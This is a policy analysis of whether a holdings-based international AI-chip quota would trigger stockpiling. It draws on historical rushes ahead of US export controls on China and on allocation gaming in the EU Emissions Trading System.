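The five American companies in CNAS's estimate planned to spend almost $700 billion in 2026 without any quota to compete for, and leaders at most of the major AI companies have said publicly that they want more chips than they can get. When buyers already take every chip on offer, the prospect of a quota makes them willing to pay more but does not increase the supply.

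For these companies, buying early is cheap. Nvidia is expected to produce 5.9 million chips this year, equivalent to 23 million H100s, or about four per chip. At $40,000 a chip, one H100-equivalent costs very roughly $10,000. Performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years, so a company that buys a year early pays about $2,400 more per H100-equivalent, plus interest. The difference may be smaller in 2027 because the memory shortage is pushing prices up.

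An extra five million H100-equivalents, about a tenth of the world's stock, would cost roughly $50 billion for the chips alone. That is less than a tenth of what the five companies planned to spend this year, but they have less spare cash than they used to. As of June, their capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Buying the extra chips would mean borrowing, issuing shares or drawing on cash reserves, and lenders would want to know what the chips would earn if a cap left them idle.

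The desire for a larger quota could increase the total number of chips over two years, but probably not by much compared with the growth already under way. If it caused deliveries to grow threefold in the second year instead of 2.5-fold, the world's stock after 24 months would be about 8% larger than otherwise.

The motive would have more effect on who gets the chips. Under a fixed-total cap, small holders gain more quota per added chip because of the factor 1 − s. If the treaty gives quotas to companies, Google, with a quarter of the world's compute, gains three quarters as much per chip as a very small company. If the treaty gives them to countries, the United States gains 0.28 of the average quota per chip and China gains 0.9. If both countries value quota equally, China should be willing to pay about three times as much as the United States for the quota that comes with a chip. In an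 open market, many chips would move to China, but American export controls prevent most of that trade.

### How far shares could move

Let f be the fraction of the counted stock that arrives after the announcement. A party that starts with a share s and receives a share q of the new chips ends up with

(1 − f)s + fq.

So each additional percentage point of deliveries raises its final share by f points. The table starts from 53 million H100-equivalents at the beginning of 2027 and assumes that deliveries keep growing 2.5-fold each year. China starts with 10% and then receives either 3% or 20% of new deliveries. The 3% figure is slightly more than Huawei's share of world output in 2026.

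| Time until the count | World stock at the count | Fraction that is new (f) | China's share with 3% of deliveries | China's share with 20% of deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 85 million | 38% | 7% | 14% |
| 12 months | 136 million | 61% | 6% | 16% |
| 24 months | 342 million | 84% | 4% | 18% |

The memory shortage may well slow this growth. If deliveries stayed at their late-2026 level, the new fraction would be 30%, 46% and 63%, so shares could still change a lot.

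To get 20% of deliveries in 2027, China would need about 16.5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 19 times what Huawei will make this year. Most would have to come from abroad. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, which counts as one H100-equivalent. McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that three million H200s in a year would be more than China could make itself until 2028 or 2029. Yet if China received three million in 2027 on top of 3% of world deliveries, its share at the end of the year would be about 8%, lower than at the start.

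Under export controls, China's share of chips falls each month, so China should want the count to come early, while the United States can improve its position by waiting. If supplies were unlimited, the smaller holder would instead use any delay to catch up.

### Who could gain

Companies with standing orders are best placed to add chips quickly. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, doubled its shipments of them between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A newcomer could not get an increase of that size in one quarter at any price, because Google and Broadcom must have arranged the production well beforehand. Google could also raise its count without making more chips, by renting out TPUs it had planned to sell. Anthropic, for example, planned to buy a large number of them in 2026.

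Anthropic and OpenAI rent almost all their compute, so they would get small quotas if only owned chips counted, and would have a strong reason to buy chips beforehand. OpenAI has already expanded quickly by renting. It was using the equivalent of 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. The world's stock tripled over the same year, so OpenAI's share of it rose by nearly half. But cloud companies owned most of the chips OpenAI used, and they might be reluctant to sell them if each one carried a quota.

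Governments can do things that companies cannot. Taiwan could stop chips leaving the island, and South Korea could hold back memory. The United States could extend its export controls to countries that now buy freely. About 18% of AI compute has gone to countries other than the United States and China. If Washington diverted all deliveries bound for those countries to American buyers for a year, the American share would rise from 72% to about 83%, and theirs would fall to 7%. Diverting everything would anger the allies whose factories and machines the industry depends on, so a partial diversion seems more likely.

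China can direct its own companies and pay above the market price, but it cannot quickly end its memory shortage by spending more. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. About 510,000 of those chips depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and the stockpile runs out this year in Epoch AI's model. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei also had ten times as much usable smuggled memory as China's entire domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. Chips like the 950PR are probably China's best chance of increasing its chip count through domestic production, but they need factory capacity that other Chinese products also use.

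Under a fixed-total cap, countries that start late would gain the most from each extra chip, but they are also the least able to get more. Europe has about 5% of the world's AI compute. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* describes a scenario in which Europe decides in 2026 to raise its share to 15%. Most of the new capacity arrives in 2030 and 2031 because large data centres take so long to build, so a count in 2028 would miss nearly all of it. A European government could buy chips sooner and store them, or rent space in data centres abroad, but it would be bidding against companies that reserved their supplies a year or more earlier.

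## What did chip buyers do when they expected export controls?

Since 2019 the United States has repeatedly cut Chinese companies off from advanced chips, usually after newspapers had reported that it was planning to. The months between the warning and the cut-off are the closest thing to a test of how chip buyers behave before a deadline. Buyers generally placed large orders within weeks of the warning, but how much they received before the cut-off varied widely.

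| What the US restricted | First clear public warning | Took effect | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips made for Huawei | May 2020 | September 2020 | 4 |
| Nvidia's A800 | June 2023 | October 2023 | 4 |
| High-bandwidth memory | July 2024 | December 2024 | 5 |
| Nvidia's H20 | January 2025 | April 2025 | 2½ |
| Chips for about 120 countries (AI Diffusion Rule) | January 2025 | Due May 2025, withdrawn | 4 |
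| Chips that Chinese firms rent abroad | August 2026 | November 2026 | 3 |

### Huawei's warehouses

In May 2019 the US government barred American suppliers from selling to Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, without a licence. Huawei could still design its own chips and have TSMC make them. On 15 May 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes export controls, extended the restriction to chips made for Huawei in any factory using American equipment. It let TSMC keep shipping chips already in production until 14 September.

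Huawei was already stockpiling in 2019. According to its annual report, its inventories were worth 167.4 billion yuan (about $24 billion) at the end of that year, up 73% from a year earlier, while its sales grew by 19%. If inventories had only grown as fast as sales, they would have been about 115 billion yuan. The other 52 billion or so (about $7.5 billion) is a fair estimate of the stockpiling, although some of it was finished equipment and parts other than chips.

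The four-month grace period added less to Huawei's stockpile than it might have. TSMC told investors in July that it had taken no new orders from Huawei since 15 May, so Huawei could collect only chips already in production. Guo Ping, one of Huawei's chairmen, said on 23 September that the last chips had reached the warehouse about a week earlier. According to the research firm Counterpoint, Huawei's stock of its own phone chips lasted until 2022.

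### Nvidia's chips for China

BIS barred Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with the A800, which calculated as fast as its older A100 but exchanged data with other chips slowly enough to be legal. In late June 2023, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials wanted to ban the A800 too. By 9 August, according to the Financial Times, Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $1 billion of A800s, about 100,000 chips, for delivery that year and another $4 billion of Nvidia chips for 2024. The 100,000 A800s have about the same total processing speed as 32,000 H100s.

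The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the ban on 17 October 2023, and it was to take effect on 17 November, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia had finished its 2023 deliveries and was trying to ship some 2024 orders before the ban took effect, which is direct evidence that it tried to move orders forward. But on 23 October, two days before BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) appeared in the Federal Register, the government told Nvidia that the restriction on its main data-centre chips applied immediately. About $5 billion of orders were then at risk of cancellation.

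Nvidia's quarterly filings allow a rough estimate of how much of its growth in China came from the rush to buy before export controls rather than from the AI boom. Its revenue from China, including Hong Kong, rose 47%, from $2.74 billion in the quarter to July 2023 to $4.03 billion in the quarter to October. Revenue from the rest of the world rose 31%. If revenue from China had grown at that rate, it would have reached about $3.6 billion, about $450 million less than it did. That difference is small given that buyers had four months' warning, but Nvidia could not meet demand anywhere in 2023, and sending more chips to China would have meant sending fewer elsewhere. Even so, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors in November that the company had enough chips for at least a couple more generations of its AI model.

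The same thing happened faster with Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20. Bloomberg reported in late January 2025 that US officials were discussing a ban. Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s in the first three months of the year, according to press reports Reuters relayed in early April. On 9 April the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell them, with no grace period.

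Nvidia reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion for that quarter and said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion. Its total revenue from China was about $5.5 billion, the same as in the quarter before. With the blocked shipments, it would have been about $8 billion, an increase of 45%, compared with 14% in the rest of the world. Buyers in China therefore tried to purchase perhaps $1.7 billion more than they would have at 14% growth, and none of that extra demand appears in Nvidia's sales.

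The jump in H20 orders may have had little to do with the ban. DeepSeek had released its R1 model in January 2025, and companies all over China wanted chips to run it. When Reuters first reported the jump in February, its sources attributed it to DeepSeek. A company could have ordered both because it needed more chips and because it feared losing access to them, and we can't tell from the orders alone how much each reason mattered.

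### Memory and machines

The largest stockpile that has been estimated was of high-bandwidth memory. Bloomberg reported at the end of July 2024 that the US was considering a ban on selling it to China. A week later, Reuters reported that Huawei, Baidu and some smaller companies had been stockpiling it since early 2024, and that China had provided about 30% of Samsung's high-bandwidth memory revenue in the first half of 2024.

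The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) was one of two rules that followed, both of which took effect on 2 December. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* notes that companies had until 31 December to comply for certain items. The memory was one of these items, so its sellers had four weeks before a publicly known deadline.

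The research firm SemiAnalysis later estimated that China had accumulated about 13 million stacks of the memory, 11.4 million of them from Samsung. At eight stacks per chip, that is enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs. It is hard to say how many of those stacks Chinese chipmakers would have bought anyway. But in Epoch AI's model, Huawei is still using its foreign memory in 2026, two years after the deadline, so it clearly bought more than it needed at the time.

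The evidence on chipmaking machines is less clear. Chinese spending on them rose from $36.6 billion in 2023 to $49.6 billion in 2024, according to the industry association SEMI, while spending in the rest of the world fell by about 3%. The Dutch company ASML, whose machines print circuits onto wafers, made 49% of its machine sales to China in the first half of 2024 and 27% in the last quarter. Going by these figures, Chinese factories seem to have rushed to buy before the December rules and then slowed their purchases.

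ASML had a different explanation when China's share first jumped, in 2023. For two years it had been able to fill less than half of its Chinese orders, and it caught up when customers elsewhere postponed theirs. If buyers only move orders forward, they should buy less afterwards. ASML expected such a drop and forecast in late 2024 that China would provide about 20% of its revenue in 2025, but China's share of machine sales turned out to be about a third. Most of the 2024 purchases were therefore probably for ordinary expansion, which Beijing was subsidising heavily. Chinese chipmakers had also been expecting tighter controls since October 2022, so none of these years can serve as a baseline.

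This check does not work for the A800 or the H20, because a ban stops later purchases whether or not buyers moved them forward.

### National allocations that never applied

The AI Diffusion Rule is the closest any government has come to setting chip quotas for countries. The Biden administration issued it on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office. The rule set no limit for the United States and 18 close allies, and allowed almost no chips to countries under American arms embargoes. Each of the roughly 120 countries in between would be allowed the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s for 2025 to 2027, and could double that by signing an agreement with the US government. Companies had to comply from 15 May, according to a legal summary on JD Supra, and goods already aboard a carrier could go ahead under the old terms.

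The quota was the same for India and Malta regardless of their holdings, but it rewarded early buying much as a holdings-based quota would. The limit applied only to new exports, so chips that arrived before 15 May did not count towards it. For example, a country with 20,000 H100s could have 70,000 by the end of 2027, or 80,000 if it imported another 10,000 before the deadline. Each chip bought early raised the permitted total by one, as it would under a proportional freeze with γ at one.

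The spring of 2025 is a weaker test of stockpiling than the published formula and four months' notice would suggest, because buyers had good reason to doubt that the rule would survive. A new president was about to take office when it was published, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes protests from industry and from American allies. American cloud companies could also apply for a status that let them build in the capped countries outside the national allocations, so the limit would not have bound everyone. On 13 May, two days before the deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

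A buyer who had paid extra to beat the deadline gained only the use of the chips. In the earlier model, π is the probability that the limit arrives. It was low here, and a buyer who saw that would not have spent much. Import figures for those months would not show whether buyers stockpiled, because some of these countries were importing many chips for other reasons. Chinese internet companies, for instance, spent the two years to late 2026 building data centres in Southeast Asia, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*.

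### The rule of 19 November 2026

Until last month, American law controlled where an advanced chip could go but not who could use it over the internet. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* traces this to a 2009 opinion in which BIS decided that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export. Chinese AI developers therefore rented Nvidia chips in other countries, mostly in Southeast Asia.

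Buyers had several months of hints that controls would tighten. On 31 May the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reminded sellers that companies headquartered in China needed a licence to receive advanced chips anywhere in the world. In late August The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* reported that officials were drafting a rule on rented chips, and Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* said industry might see it as early as September. By 12 November the Commerce Department was finishing the text, according to The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*.

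Chinese companies made a limited rush for chip capacity just before the rule came out. A scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive had made them fear a crackdown. On 12 November, The Business Times reported in *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) that a large cloud provider was discussing whether to lock in capacity abroad. Some companies had contacted data-centre operators about reservations, and smaller AI labs were considering it. They had hardly any time to turn these early steps into contracts, because BIS released the rule on 15 November and it took effect on 19 November. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that the department used its power to skip the usual notice and public comment.

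Under the rule, a seller needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre giving a Chinese company a "significant" amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s across linked data centres. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer's parent company is American.

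The Bureau of Industry and Security gave chips in transit a conditional 30-day exemption. It gave data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Data centres that don't get one "face future export restrictions" under the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

This made early reservations much less valuable than early purchases in the older cases. Huawei could use the chips that reached its warehouse in September 2020 for as long as they lasted. A Chinese company that reserved 5,000 H100s in Malaysia on 12 November could count on them for only about three months, unless the data centre got its licence. Anyone who guessed that the rule would cover existing contracts had little reason to hurry, which may be why the scramble was so late and tentative.

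Tencent had not brought all its purchases forward. According to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), it had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027, but is now considering moving up to half of its budget for Nvidia chips and rentals to Chinese suppliers. Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar changes. None of the three has decided how much to move, because they don't yet know how strictly Washington will enforce the rule. Chinese factories can't meet the demand, and AsiaOne's sources expect total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow.

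Sellers reacted more quickly than buyers. Within a week of the rule, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Shipping AI Servers To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026). Yicai Global describes the halt as temporary. The exemption for goods in transit presumably did not cover servers still at the factory.

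### Buying to use and buying to be counted

All these companies wanted to use the chips. A company trying to raise its chip count before a quota would have different reasons for buying and would probably buy different chips.

The H20 would have been a very poor purchase for raising a count of H100-equivalents. It sold for around $12,000 and has about 15% of an H100's processing speed, so buyers paid about $80,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with about $10,000 per H100-equivalent for Nvidia's best chips now. The $16 billion of orders comes to about 200,000 H100-equivalents, or 1% of what chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Buyers had no better legal choice, and the H20's large memory makes it good at inference.

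The value of buying a chip early also differs between a ban and a quota. A company expecting a ban won't be able to buy the chip later, so an early purchase is worth whatever the chip can do over its life. If the company expects a quota instead, it can still buy chips afterwards, up to its limit, and an early purchase is worth only the extra quota it brings. That would make the rush before a quota weaker than the rush before a ban. However, a company that buys chips to use them stops when it has enough for the next few years, while one that buys them to raise its quota can keep buying and leave them in boxes. The export-control cases don't show which effect is larger.

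In all of these cases, only China was in a hurry, so Nvidia and Samsung could have diverted chips or memory from customers who had no deadline. If every country expected its chips to be counted, they would all bid for the same chips, and a given amount of money would raise a party's share by less.

The speed of the response is more likely to carry over, since it depends on how quickly companies learn of a rule and place an order, and little on why they want the chips. Large buyers acted on newspaper reports without waiting for an official text. In 2023 they had $5 billion of orders in place within six weeks of the first report, though some of those orders may have predated that report. Press coverage may also make buyers look quicker than they are, because reporters are more likely to write about a rush for chips than about a company that carries on as before.

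Buyers with longer notice also seem to have received more deliveries. The memory buyers had five months and built a stock that lasted for years, while the H20 buyers had ten weeks and got less than a third of what they had ordered. This fits with the time it takes to make a new AI chip, which is about four months. But the products are different, and Samsung may have had more memory to spare than Nvidia had H20s.

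BIS has often given buyers little time once a decision was official. Huawei had four months in 2020. Nvidia's customers had six days in 2023 and none in April 2025, and the 2026 rule took effect four days after its release. The United States could move this quickly because it was restricting its own exports and did not need the buyers' consent. Negotiators of a chip quota would need that consent, because the governments signing the agreement would either buy chips themselves or be responsible for companies that do.

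## What does over-allocation in Europe's first carbon market show?

European governments have already negotiated quotas for industries they wanted to protect. In January 2005 the European Union opened its Emissions Trading System, which limits carbon dioxide (CO2) from power stations and factories. At first it divided the limit mostly by past emissions. In April 2006 it emerged that companies held more allowances than they needed, and the price of allowances fell by more than half in four days. The lesson for chip stockpiling depends on whether those companies had emitted more to win a bigger share or had only claimed higher emissions.

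An allowance permits its holder to emit one tonne of CO2. A company that emits more than its allowances cover has to buy the rest from a company with some to spare. The first phase, from 2005 to 2007, was a trial run with more than 12,000 installations, according to the European Commission (2004), the EU's executive body. Each of the 25 member governments drew up a national allocation plan, which set the number of allowances for the whole country and for each plant. The Commission could reject a plan in whole or in part.

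Governments had to give away at least 95% of the allowances. Only four countries chose to auction any, and together they auctioned less than 1% of the total supply. Grubb and Neuhoff (2006), in *Allocation and Competitiveness in the EU Emissions Trading Scheme*, calculated that a year's supply of about 2.2 billion allowances was worth €22 billion to €66 billion, at €10 to €30 each.

### From a plant's past emissions to its allowances

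The law dated from 2003, and the plans were due by March 2004. Governments could estimate national CO2 emissions from fuel statistics, but nearly all of them lacked figures for individual plants. Buchner, Carraro and Ellerman (2006), in *The Allocation of European Union Allowances*, drew on accounts of the process in ten countries and concluded that this lack of plant data was perhaps the biggest problem. Most governments had no legal power to demand the data in time, so they asked companies to send it voluntarily. Companies cooperated because a plant that sent no figures would get no allowances. Where older figures existed, the new ones could differ from them by up to 20%.

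The lack of data also limited which years countries could use as a baseline. Germany had wanted to use 1990, which would have rewarded companies for cutting emissions since then, but nobody could reconstruct what each plant had emitted that year. Most countries used average emissions over a few recent years ending in 2003.

Take a paper mill that emitted 90,000, 100,000 and 110,000 tonnes in 2001, 2002 and 2003. (The numbers are invented, but the steps are typical.) Its baseline is the average, 100,000 tonnes. All the country's paper mills together have a baseline of 10 million tonnes, so this mill's share is 1%. The government expects the industry's emissions to grow by 6%, and it sets aside 2% of the industry's allowances for new factories. The mill then receives

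10,000,000 × 1.06 × 0.98 × 1% = 103,880 allowances a year.

In the formula A = γH, γ is about 1.04, so the mill gets more than it used to emit.

A power station would usually have done worse. Most western governments gave industry what they thought it would need and took any shortage out of the electricity companies' share, because power stations had no competitors outside the EU and some could burn gas instead of coal. If the electricity sector was 5% short, a power station with a baseline of 5 million tonnes would get 4.75 million allowances.

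The mill's owner could try to raise the mill's baseline. Britain, for example, let companies leave out an unrepresentative year. If the owner drops the mill's lowest year and no other mill's owner does the same, the baseline rises to 105,000 tonnes and the mill's allowances to about 109,000, while the other mills get fewer. Or the owner could join the other owners in persuading the government that the whole industry will grow by 10%. Each mill's allowances would then rise by nearly 4%, and the power stations would get fewer unless the government raised the national total.

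Companies therefore had a reason to challenge their competitors' baselines, but every company in an industry wanted a high growth forecast. British officials started with 14 industry groups and ended with 52, because some groups of plants expected to grow at different rates from the rest of their industry. Buchner and colleagues think companies could game the forecasts to some extent. They also found that forecasts held demands down, because a sensible forecast for an industry is lower than the total its companies would request to be safe.

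The Commission then cut 290 million allowances from the plans, spread over the three years. The cap was still loose. Grubb and Neuhoff estimate that it required companies to emit about 1% less than expected, whereas the American sulphur dioxide market began with a cut of more than half from past emissions.

### The first verified figures

On Tuesday 25 April 2006, the Netherlands and the Czech Republic announced that their plants had emitted 7% and 15% less in 2005 than their allowances permitted. France and part of Belgium reported surpluses soon afterwards, and Spain's shortage was smaller than traders had expected. The price of an allowance fell from €29.20 at Monday's close to €13.35 by Friday. By January 2007 it was about €5, according to *EU Emission Trading* (Schleich, Betz and Rogge, 2007).

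In *Over-Allocation or Abatement?*, Ellerman and Buchner (2006) found that plants received 2,088 million allowances for 2005 and emitted 2,007 million tonnes, leaving a surplus of 81 million allowances, or 3.9% of the allocation. Governments held back roughly another 85 million allowances a year for new factories, auctions and other purposes. After adding data for 2006, Ellerman and Buchner (2008) found that emissions were about 3% below the allocation.

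| Country | Allowances for 2005 (millions) | Emissions (million tonnes) | Surplus or shortage | Net ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 206.0 | 242.5 | −17.7% | −0.72 |
| Spain | 172.1 | 182.9 | −6.3% | −0.31 |
| Germany | 495.0 | 474.0 | +4.2% | +0.45 |
| France | 150.4 | 131.3 | +12.7% | +0.82 |
| Denmark | 37.3 | 26.5 | +29.0% | +0.99 |
| Lithuania | 13.5 | 6.6 | +51.1% | +1.00 |

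A surplus of allowances does not prove that a government gave out too many. A factory that cuts its emissions to sell allowances ends the year with a surplus, and so does one that has lost customers. Ellerman and Buchner reserve the term "over-allocation" for allowances beyond what plants would have emitted without the market.

Ellerman and Buchner looked for over-allocation by comparing the plants within each country. If a country has a surplus because some plants cut emissions or had a bad year, other plants should still be short, so if nearly every plant has a surplus, the government probably gave out too many allowances. Their "net ratio" for a country with a surplus is the country's surplus divided by the combined surplus of the plants that had one. For a country with a shortage, they do the same with shortages and make the ratio negative. In Lithuania only three plants were short, so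 the ratio is almost one. In Germany 605 plants were short and 1,239 had a surplus. Twelve countries had a ratio above 0.6, and their combined surplus was about 100 million allowances, which Ellerman and Buchner treat as the most that over-allocation could explain in 2005.

Denmark is a good reason to be careful with this measure. It had run its own carbon market before the European one and so had reliable plant data, yet its ratio is almost as high as Lithuania's. This is partly because Denmark handed out 40% of its three-year allocation in the first year. With an even split, its surplus would have been about 15% instead of 29%. Danish emissions also depend on rainfall in Norway and Sweden, because Danish coal plants sell more electricity there when hydroelectric reservoirs are low.

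Ellerman and Buchner also estimated how much companies had cut emissions. They took the companies' own baseline figures, which totalled 2,078 million tonnes, and adjusted them for economic growth and the trend in CO2 per unit of output. They calculated that the plants would have emitted 2,150 million tonnes in 2005 without the market, about 144 million more than they did. If companies had exaggerated their baselines, the real cuts were smaller. There would have been no cuts at all if baselines were 5% too high in western Europe and 12% too high in the east, but Ellerman and Buchner thought both figures unlikely. They suggested that real cuts might account for about half of the 144 million tonnes, though they admitted that this share was arbitrary.

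Anderson and Di Maria (2011), in *Abatement and allocation in the pilot phase of the EU ETS*, used a statistical model of earlier industrial emissions to estimate what each country would have emitted in all three years without the market. They found over-allocation of about 280 million allowances, roughly 4.5% of the total, and emissions cuts of 247 million tonnes. They also found 73 million tonnes of "emissions inflation", meaning emissions above the model's estimates, and suggested that uncertainty about future policy might have caused it.

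These estimates are fragile. An earlier version with the same title, Anderson, Di Maria and Convery (2009), put over-allocation at 376 million tonnes, cuts at 107 million and emissions inflation at 119 million. Those figures imply that the market slightly increased Europe's emissions, whereas the published ones imply a reduction of 174 million tonnes.

### Where the surplus came from

Ellerman and Buchner's figures imply that, across Europe as a whole, only 10 million of the surplus allowances arose because governments gave existing plants more than their baseline emissions. The other 71 million arose because plants emitted less in 2005 than their baselines, even though the EU's economy had grown by almost 6% since 2002. Either companies had made real cuts or the baselines were too high.

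Growth forecasts therefore can't account for most of Europe's 2005 surplus, although they mattered in some countries. Poland, the Czech Republic, Sweden, Spain and Denmark set their allowance totals between 3% and 13% above recent emissions. Governments also assumed growth when they reserved allowances for new factories, and those allowances added to the surplus as they were released.

Even people with no motive to inflate emissions forecasts got them wrong. Traders overestimated emissions too, although they would have profited from knowing the true figure. On 21 April 2006, four days before the first announcements, a trade newsletter ran a guest editorial headed "CO2 price still too low". But Grubb and Neuhoff point out that forecasts used to allocate allowances tend to be too high, which suggests that self-interest added to the honest mistakes.

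The poor plant data is a more likely cause of high baselines. In 2008 the European Commission blamed the excess mainly on forecasts and the lack of verified figures, and Bogachev and Venmans (2026) also link over-allocation to the missing data. But honest errors should have made some baselines too low and others too high, so a surplus across Europe requires errors that mostly run in one direction. Ellerman and Buchner note that companies had a reason to choose the higher figure in doubtful cases. Officials checked the submissions against other records where they could, and competitors would have objected to obvious exaggeration. As of 2006 nobody had measured how much exaggeration got through. Some probably did, but less than the 5% and 12% that would rule out any cuts.

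Governments' wish to protect their own industries is easier to show, because most of them asked for too many allowances again even when they had good data. They had verified emissions for 2005 when they wrote their plans for the second phase, 2008 to 2012. Schleich and colleagues compared 15 of these plans that were settled or nearly settled by early 2007. The Commission had cut them by 134 million allowances a year, or 9.6%, and among those it had formally assessed, only Britain's and Slovenia's escaped a cut. It cut the newer member states' totals by about 30% and the older ones' by about 8%. Some eastern governments may have expected fast growth, but Germany, with a mature economy, also lost almost 29 million allowances a year.

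Britain, by contrast, set its first total about 10% below recent emissions, and its plants ended 2005 far short of allowances, partly because high gas prices had made coal more attractive. Buchner and colleagues also doubt that lobbying explains everything. Existing companies generally did not ask for free allowances for newcomers, because these came out of the same total, yet all 25 governments provided them. Ministers wanted new factories and worried that investors would build in a neighbouring country that offered more.

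Companies may have burned extra fuel to raise their baselines, but few had the chance, because most of the years that counted were over before the EU adopted the law. A company could have started in March 2000, when the Commission publicly suggested a carbon market, but it would have been spending money on a scheme whose rules did not yet exist. The best opportunities came from exceptions in Spain, Denmark and the Czech Republic, which let some plants use their latest figures if these were higher than the standard average. In the Czech Republic, those figures could be from 2004.

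If firms had really increased their emissions before 2004 and then returned to normal, the totals would look the same as if firms had exaggerated their reports, so the totals can't rule this out. But the timing makes it a poor explanation. The inflated emissions that Anderson and Di Maria estimate came later, in 2005 to 2007, and those emissions can't have caused the surplus because they used up allowances.

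The first phase is therefore good evidence that companies and governments will make generous claims when quotas depend on them. It gives little support to the fear of a physical rush, but it doesn't show that companies wouldn't rush if they had time, because the baseline years had nearly all passed. A chip agreement would also lack a body like the Commission, which could cut every government's request. The United States and China would each have a strong reason to dispute the other's figures, as competing paper mills did, but neither could impose a number.

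### Would 2005 count again?

After the market opened, companies could still affect their second-phase allowances. Grubb and Neuhoff warned in 2006 that using 2005 as the base year would create the problem Böhringer and Lange had modelled, in which companies keep their emissions up to earn more allowances later.

A company could have gained a lot by emitting more in 2005. Suppose it expected 2005 to be the only base year and the allowance price to stay at €25. An extra tonne of CO2 that year would use up one allowance but could bring the company five more, one for each year from 2008 to 2012. If 2005 were one of three base years, the extra tonne would bring about 1.7 allowances, still more than it used up. But the company would also have to pay for the extra fuel and find a use for the extra output.

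The rules were uncertain for most of 2005. The European Commission's *Further guidance on allocation plans for the 2008 to 2012 trading period* (2005) came out on 22 December, when companies had nine days left to change that year's emissions. When the Commission released the verified figures the following May, it suggested that governments consider them in their new plans. In November 2006, the European Commission (2006) judged the first ten plans for the second phase. It treated 2005 emissions as generally representative and adjusted them for expected growth and changes in carbon intensity.

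So a country whose plants had emitted a lot in 2005 got a higher total. Whether an individual plant gained depended on how its government divided that total. Grubb and Neuhoff note that a national total can be based on recent emissions without distorting how plants operate, provided that each plant's share is based on something else. But most governments continued to divide allowances by plants' historical emissions, though the base years varied.

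It is hard to tell how many companies responded. The only direct estimate, 73 million tonnes of inflation, is about 1.2% of emissions over the three years. It would also include anything the model failed to predict, perhaps some of the switch from gas to coal. Ellerman and Buchner's figures suggest that any deliberate increase in 2005 was smaller than the cuts other plants were making.

The incentive was also weaker than it would be for chips, because a European plant had to hand over an allowance for every tonne it emitted in 2005, even if it hoped to gain from those emissions in 2008. A company that buys chips before a quota exists doesn't have to give up any quota.

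### Cement plants at the 50% line

The clearest case of companies changing real output came in the third phase, which began in 2013. By then the EU had replaced the national formulas with a common one for free allowances. For a factory that existed before the phase began, the formula was

free allowances = correction factor × benchmark × historical output × activity factor.

The benchmark was an amount of CO2 per tonne of product, generally based on the cleanest 10% of plants in 2007 and 2008. Historical output was the plant's median for 2005 to 2008 or for 2009 to 2010, whichever was higher. The correction factor, 0.9427 in 2013, reduced every plant's allowances by the same proportion and fell each year. A company could not change any of these by running its plants differently, because the base years had ended by the time the EU adopted the rules in 2011.

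The EU did not want to give a full allocation to plants that were barely running, so it scaled each plant's allocation by an activity factor. The factor dropped to a half if the plant's output in the previous year was below 50% of its historical level, to a quarter if it was below 25%, and to zero if it was below 10%.

Branger and colleagues give an example in their study of plants that make clinker for cement. A plant that historically produced a million tonnes a year now has customers for only 400,000. If it makes another 100,000 tonnes, it reaches the 50% threshold and keeps its full allocation, which saves it €3.25 million at €9 an allowance. It needs €0.72 million worth of allowances to cover the extra emissions, which leaves about €2.5 million, or €25 for each extra tonne. Shipping a tonne of clinker from Alexandria to Rotterdam cost roughly €20 at the time, so the company could afford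 to send the clinker a long way and sell it cheaply.

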